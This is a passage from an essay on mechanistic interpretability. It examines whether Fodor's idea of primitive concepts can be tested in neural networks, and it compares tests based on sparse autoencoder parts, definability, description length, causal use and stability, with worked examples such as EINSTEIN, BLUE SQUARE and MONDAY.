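Finally, the test needs a way to recognise the same unit at different points in training, because otherwise we cannot say whether a unit is new. Cosine similarity between directions is a poor guide. Suppose the direction for algebra turns 90 degrees over four checkpoints, in three steps of 30 degrees. Each step has a similarity of 0.87, above the usual threshold of 0.7, but the last direction is perpendicular to the first. If the later layers' weights turned with it, the network may have had the same concept throughout.

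### No parts in the vehicle

Applied to a network, Fodor's criterion requires a part to be more than a direction that helps rebuild another direction, since any vector can be written as a sum of others in infinitely many ways. A reasonable test would require the network to use the same part elsewhere with the same meaning. For example, if EINSTEIN contains GERMAN, the network should represent Beethoven partly with the same GERMAN direction.

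The best evidence for such parts comes from the meta-SAE of Leask and colleagues, whose entries for science, fame and Germany recur across many latents. But recurrence alone doesn't make something a part. Zhang and Wang note that a language model's activation vectors cluster around a common average direction. Every vector contains some of that direction, so by recurrence alone it would count as a part of every concept, even though it doesn't help distinguish one concept from another.

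The test can also miss what matters to Fodor, because R could pass it even though P and Q define it.

### No definition in other features

A test for definitions would check whether the other features alone can predict when a feature is present. If some combination of them always predicts this correctly, the feature is complex. For instance, a feature for the letter L could be defined as "capital L or lowercase l".

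But features can be defined in terms of each other. "Capital L" can be defined as "the letter L, and a capital". Each of P, Q and R can be defined from the other two, so none of them is primitive if we test them one at a time. If we instead remove each definable feature as we find it, the features that remain depend on which one we remove first. Removing R first leaves P and Q, while removing P first leaves Q and R.

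The best evidence that some concepts can't be defined is still the long record of failed attempts to define words such as "paint". That record concerns people's concepts, and a definition may always exist that no one has found. The search for definitions is easier to automate for a network, but it has to start from a list of features, so every doubt about the dictionary that supplied the list also applies to the search's results.

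### What mistakes reveal about primitives

Psychologists have found a way to choose between sets of primitives that can define each other. *The Logical Primitives of Thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2016) starts from the observation that people learn short rules more easily than long ones. A rule's length depends on the primitives used to state it. With "and", "or" and "not", the rule "red or square" is much shorter than "exactly one of red and square", but the two are equally short for someone who also has a primitive for "exactly one of". The rules people learn easily are therefore evidence about which primitives they have. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue" relies on the same link between simplicity and the choice of primitives. (The Goodman who co-wrote the 2016 paper is the psychologist Noah Goodman.)

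They taught 108 concepts to 1,596 people online. Participants saw a set of coloured shapes, guessed which ones were "wudsy", saw the correct answers and went on to the next set. The researchers then modelled a learner who gives shorter rules a higher probability, and asked which primitives made this learner's answers, including its mistakes, most like people's. They fitted the model on one sequence of examples for each concept and tested it on another. These are some of the scores for concepts that need only simple logic, where a score closer to zero is better:

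| Logical primitives | Score on the new sequence |
|---|---|
| and, or, not, if–then, if and only if | −16,297 |
| and, or, not, if and only if | −16,305 |
| and, or, not | −16,427 |
| "not both" only | −16,816 |
| "neither" only | −16,860 |

Every set in the table can express the same rules. "Not both" is enough to define all the other operations, but "A or B" then takes three uses of it, and people do not learn as if "or" were that complicated. The model with the richest set accounted for 88% of the variation in people's answers. The data were not enough to tell the best few sets apart, and a cautious statistical test found no clear difference between the richest set and "and, or, not".

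This is a good model for a test because it can give a definite answer when expressive power can't. It also shows that a set of primitives may be redundant, since people may have "if and only if" as a primitive even though it can be defined from "and", "or" and "not". But the experiment tested only the logical words and took RED and CIRCLE as given. Piantadosi and colleagues also point out that adults may have built some of these primitives earlier in life. Their method therefore finds the units that a learner has ready for use, but it doesn't show that those units have no parts or can't be learned.

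A similar experiment could train a network on many new concepts, starting from one checkpoint, and compare the network's mistakes with those predicted by rival sets of features. This would require assuming that training favours short combinations of the network's own features. But training also favours strong and frequent signals, so a concept might be slow to learn because its signal is weak rather than because its definition is long.

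### The shortest total description

Another way to choose between dictionaries is to ask which one gives the shortest description of the activation vectors. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending the vectors to a friend as a code for each vector, plus the dictionary needed to decode them. With enough vectors, the dictionary adds almost nothing to the total, so the codes matter most. For each active latent, the sender has to state its strength, which takes B bits, and say which of the D latents it is, which takes log₂D bits:

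description length ≈ L0 × (B + log₂D)

A wider dictionary can use fewer latents, but naming each one costs more. Let the strengths take 7 bits each, and suppose that these SAEs are equally accurate:

| Width | L0 | Bits per active latent | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 20 | 7 + 10 = 17 | 340 |
| 1,048,576 | 13 | 7 + 20 = 27 | 351 |
| 1,048,576 | 12 | 7 + 20 = 27 | 324 |

Going from 20 active latents to 13 makes the code sparser but longer. The wide dictionary gives a shorter code only if it uses 12 or fewer active latents. Judged by sparsity alone, it would be the better dictionary in both cases.

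Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the formula to an SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. It needs 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending all 768 numbers in the activation vector at 7 bits each. A dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens would have an L0 of 1. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but its formula gives about 2,006, which is still more than the SAE needs. The comparison slightly favors the SAE, because the SAE's reconstruction loses 7% of the variance.

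"Interpretability as Compression" proposes choosing, among SAEs of equal accuracy, the one with the shortest description, called an MDL-SAE (minimal description length). In a test on images of handwritten digits, narrow SAEs with many active latents learned small fragments, and very wide ones learned something close to whole digits. The SAE with the shortest description was in between, and its latents represented pen strokes that several digits share. The result is appealing, but the SAEs described the images themselves, not activations inside a network.

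The proposal gives a definite rule for when a combination deserves its own latent. Suppose A and B each occur in 10% of inputs. An SAE can use two latents, or three that never occur together: "A only", "B only" and "both". If we count only the bits for saying which latents are on, and code each latent separately, a latent that is on with probability p costs

H(p) = −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

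| How often A and B occur together | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (by chance) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Three latents are always sparser, but they shorten the description only when A and B are strongly correlated. By description length, "A and B" is a composite in the first row and a unit in the second.

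Both rows could describe the same network reading different texts, so the verdict partly reflects the texts. It also depends on the code. Take the case in which 20% of inputs mention animals and half of those mention birds:

| Latents and code | Bits |
|---|---|
| ANIMAL and BIRD, coded separately | 1.19 |
| BIRD and OTHER ANIMAL, coded separately | 0.94 |
| ANIMAL first, then BIRD only if ANIMAL is on | 0.92 |

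Including a general latent for animals makes the description longer if each latent is coded separately, but shorter if the code uses the fact that every bird is an animal. Ayonrinde and colleagues take this as a reason to build SAEs with a hierarchy, but it also means that the shortest description doesn't identify the primitives until someone has chosen a code.

The same problem arises for any two sets of features that can define each other. Each set determines exactly when the other's features are present, so the best possible code is equally long for both. Coding each feature separately can break the tie, because the total is shorter for features that vary independently. Suppose P and Q are independent, and R is present when exactly one of them is. If P and Q are each present 10% of the time, coding P and Q takes 0.94 bits and coding P and R takes 1.15. If they are each present half of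 the time, both pairs take 2 bits, so the test doesn't favour either pair.

### Separate use by later layers

A causal test asks what the rest of the network does with a unit. Suppose the activation vector for Einstein contains a "scientist" direction and a "German" direction, each at strength 1. We remove one at a time and measure how strongly the model favours the words "physics" and "Berlin":

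| Edit | Parts used separately: physics, Berlin | Used as a whole: physics, Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Remove "scientist" | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Remove "German" | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the middle column, a separate later neuron reads each part. In the last column, a single neuron adds the two strengths, subtracts 1 and promotes both words, so it needs both parts. This doesn't show that EINSTEIN is primitive, because the neuron may be combining two concepts that the network also uses separately. We would have to check whether anything in the network reads "German" alone when the text is about Beethoven. One clear case of separate use is enough to show that a unit is complex, but we can't prove that a unit is primitive by searching for such cases and finding none.

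*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) shows why a joint effect is not enough to establish primitiveness. It studies how language models judge claims that involve negation, focusing on two variables that the researchers located separately. One works like a gate, and the other carries the difference between true and false. The researchers started with the gate closed, copied in the values of one or both variables from other inputs, and checked whether the model gave the expected label. In Phi-4 Mini, the better of the two single edits produced the expected "false" in 0.5% of cases, and the joint edit did so in 62.8%. For "true", the figures were 12.5% and 92.3%. The variables clearly interact, even though they are separate. The paper adds that the second variable may change its meaning when the gate opens, so the experiment doesn't show that the model multiplies two variables with fixed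 meanings.

*Beyond the Readout* (2026) comes closer to showing separate use. It divides a model's representation of a number into two components, the first of which directly affects the digit being written, while the second does not. When the components came from numbers with different first digits, the model's next digit followed the first component. When the numbers shared a first digit, such as 47 and 43, changing only the second component shifted the continuation towards 43. The representation therefore has two parts with different functions. But the second component carries information about which number is represented, so the parts need not be simpler concepts such as FORTY and SEVEN.

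The same kind of test can show that two latents are one unit. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, Zhang and Wang found one latent that was active on "the" and another that was active on words such as "whose". In their sample, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. Zhang and Wang then added each latent's direction to the activation vector on 18 prompts where neither latent was active. Both made the word "aim" more likely, and their overall effects on the output had a similarity of 0.943. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding, meaning that the SAE has divided one direction between contexts. Judged by their effects, the latents are roughly one unit, even though they rarely activate together. The evidence is limited to one pair of latents and a small set of prompts.

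This candidate comes closest to what Fodor needs, since it concerns the network's own operations, but it is hard to carry out. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) proves that editing one feature distorts the output only a little if the feature directions are almost perpendicular. Otherwise, the edit can change other features too. If "scientist" and "German" have a similarity of 0.3, subtracting "scientist" also lowers the reading along "German" from 1.3 to 1. An edit can also break the model, so *Decodability is Not Causality* counts an effect only if the model still gives a well-formed answer, and its main edit removed just 5.7% of the activation vector's length.

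A result from one context may not carry over to another. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues that a latent can make a coherent contribution without pushing the output in the same direction each time. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reduces the dependence on chosen prompts by calculating from the weights how the next attention layer would use what a latent adds. This calculation covers only that layer, and a much later layer might use a concept's parts separately.

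### Stability across dictionaries

Under the last candidate test, a latent is primitive if it also appears in dictionaries of other widths and in those trained from other seeds. The best evidence for this test is that Peng and colleagues found about 70% of the directions in a 4,096-latent dictionary in every larger dictionary they trained.

A stability test gives consistent verdicts almost by definition, but those verdicts can be right or wrong for reasons unrelated to primitiveness. Dorrell shows that dictionary learning reliably separates features when switching one off leaves the range of the others unchanged. Mathematics and algebra fail this condition, so their latents may be unstable even if the network represents the two separately.

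Peng and colleagues compare dictionaries to human languages, which have words for many of the same concepts. Linguists keep lists of concepts that have a word in essentially every language, such as RED, RIVER and KNEE. But appearing in every language, or in every dictionary, doesn't show that a concept is primitive. Every language may have a word for knees because everybody has knees and needs to talk about them, and KNEE might still be a complex concept built from LEG and JOINT.

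### How far to trust the measurements

Most of these tests need an SAE, and usually a score for its quality. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six measures in SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. The audit repeated the measures with different random seeds, tracked them through training, and checked some of them on artificial data with 16,384 known features.

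Two measures that resemble a test of separate use, Spurious Correlation Removal and Targeted Probe Perturbation, failed badly. Both remove latents linked to one property and check whether this affects a classifier for that property but not classifiers for other properties. Spurious Correlation Removal gave an SAE built from the true features a lower score than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. When Targeted Probe Perturbation removed many latents, it gave lower scores the longer an SAE had trained. A third measure, RAVEL, tests the model itself, checking whether latents can change one attribute of an entity without side effects. Its score for avoiding side effects was highly repeatable, but Chanin could not check it against known features because RAVEL needs a real language model.

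The most reliable measures test how well a classifier trained on a few latents detects a concept, but even these can mislead. On the artificial data, almost every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, while the average similarity between its directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. An SAE can therefore detect a feature accurately and still get the feature's direction wrong, which matters for any test that looks for parts in directions.

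Chanin also compared four versions of the Matryoshka SAE, training each from three seeds. Only seven of 34 scores differed enough to distinguish the versions with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, a different version scored best for each seed. These benchmarks were designed to rank SAEs, not to identify primitives, but a test of primitiveness built on the same methods would probably be at least as noisy. The audit did not cover the measures of absorption or the meta-SAE.

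### Four cases under five tests

The table shows whether each concept would count as primitive. BASE64 is the concept that the single latent in the smallest dictionary represents, and BLUE SQUARE comes from the invented network that represents colours and shapes separately.

| Test | BASE64 | EINSTEIN | BLUE SQUARE | MONDAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No parts in the vehicle | Open | Probably not | No | Open |
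| No definition | No | Yes, so far | No | No |
| Shortest description | Not measured | Not measured | Yes, if the strengths always match | Yes, if only seven points matter |
| Used as a whole | Open | Not tested | No, if a layer uses colour alone | Open |
| Stable across dictionaries | No | Open | No | No |

BASE64 can be defined using the three narrower latents, as "letters, digits or encoded text in a base64 string". But each of those latents can be defined as base64 plus something else, so none of the four is primitive if a primitive concept must be one that can't be defined using others. Chanin and colleagues ran a removal test for the letter S, but nobody has removed what the three base64 latents have in common to see which effects remain.

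EINSTEIN probably has parts, but the known parts don't define it. Science, fame, Germany, astronomy and a capital E also nearly fit the German astronomer Johann Encke. Whatever is specific to Einstein may be in the part that the meta-SAE doesn't explain.

Tests of primitiveness give opposite results for BLUE SQUARE even though everything about its network is known. With ten colours and ten shapes, always at equal strength, naming a colour and a shape from a dictionary of 20 directions takes 22.6 bits, while naming their combination from a dictionary of 100 takes 13.6. The larger dictionary's 80 extra directions take about 430,000 bits to specify in a space of 768 dimensions, so it gives the shorter total description after about 48,000 inputs. The network still builds the vector from a colour and a shape, so the shortest description need not match the parts the network combines.

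MONDAY can be defined as the day after Sunday, but every other day can be defined the same way, so the definitions are circular and don't single out any day as primitive. Naming one of seven days takes 2.8 bits, while giving a position with two coordinates at 7 bits each takes 14. That favours seven separate units, unless the network's later layers use positions such as "very late on Monday", which would have to be tested.

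The tests give different verdicts because they examine different things. Looking for parts examines the vehicle, and looking for definitions examines relations between contents. Description length and stability both depend on the texts, but description length also depends on the code, and stability on how SAEs learn. Only the causal test examines what the network does with the unit. Better data would fill in the table's open cells but would not resolve the differences between its rows.

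### Would a combined or graded test serve Fodor?

Few concepts would pass all five tests, judging by the table, so if a primitive had to pass them all, Fodor's claim that most concepts are primitive would probably be false of a network. If passing any one test were enough, most concepts might qualify, but so would BLUE SQUARE. The network could build BLUE SQUARE from concepts it already has, so counting it as primitive would cast doubt on the claim that primitives cannot be built.

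A graded test would avoid drawing a sharp line between primitive and complex concepts. If a network could already express most of what distinguishes EINSTEIN from everyone else, the concept would be mostly complex, and Fodor's argument would apply only to the rest. This would preserve part of the argument, but not its conclusion that nearly all concepts are unlearned, because counting the unlearned concepts requires a cut-off. The grade also needs a meaningful unit. The percentage of a direction's variance that a meta-SAE explains, such as 55%, does not measure how much of the concept it explains.

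Above all, Fodor's argument requires a guarantee that the network could not have built the new concept earlier. A test could check whether the later concept can be computed from the features of an earlier checkpoint. Using an earlier checkpoint also avoids the problem of circular definitions. If the early network has P and Q but not R, it does not matter that P could be defined from Q and R, because R was not yet available.

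Such a test needs a limit on computation, because a sufficiently powerful program could usually work out almost anything about the input from early activation vectors. A fair limit would be what the network's remaining layers can compute. The early network can build R from P and Q with two layers left, but not with a single neuron. The result would therefore depend on where in the network the concept has to be available, which is a fact about the network rather than a choice of dictionary.

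But this is no longer a test of primitiveness. Although Fodor used one word both for concepts that have no parts and for concepts that a learner cannot build, in a network a concept can have either property without the other. R can have no parts and still be within the earlier network's reach, while ALGEBRA can be out of reach despite having parts, if it combines MATHEMATICS with a new signal.
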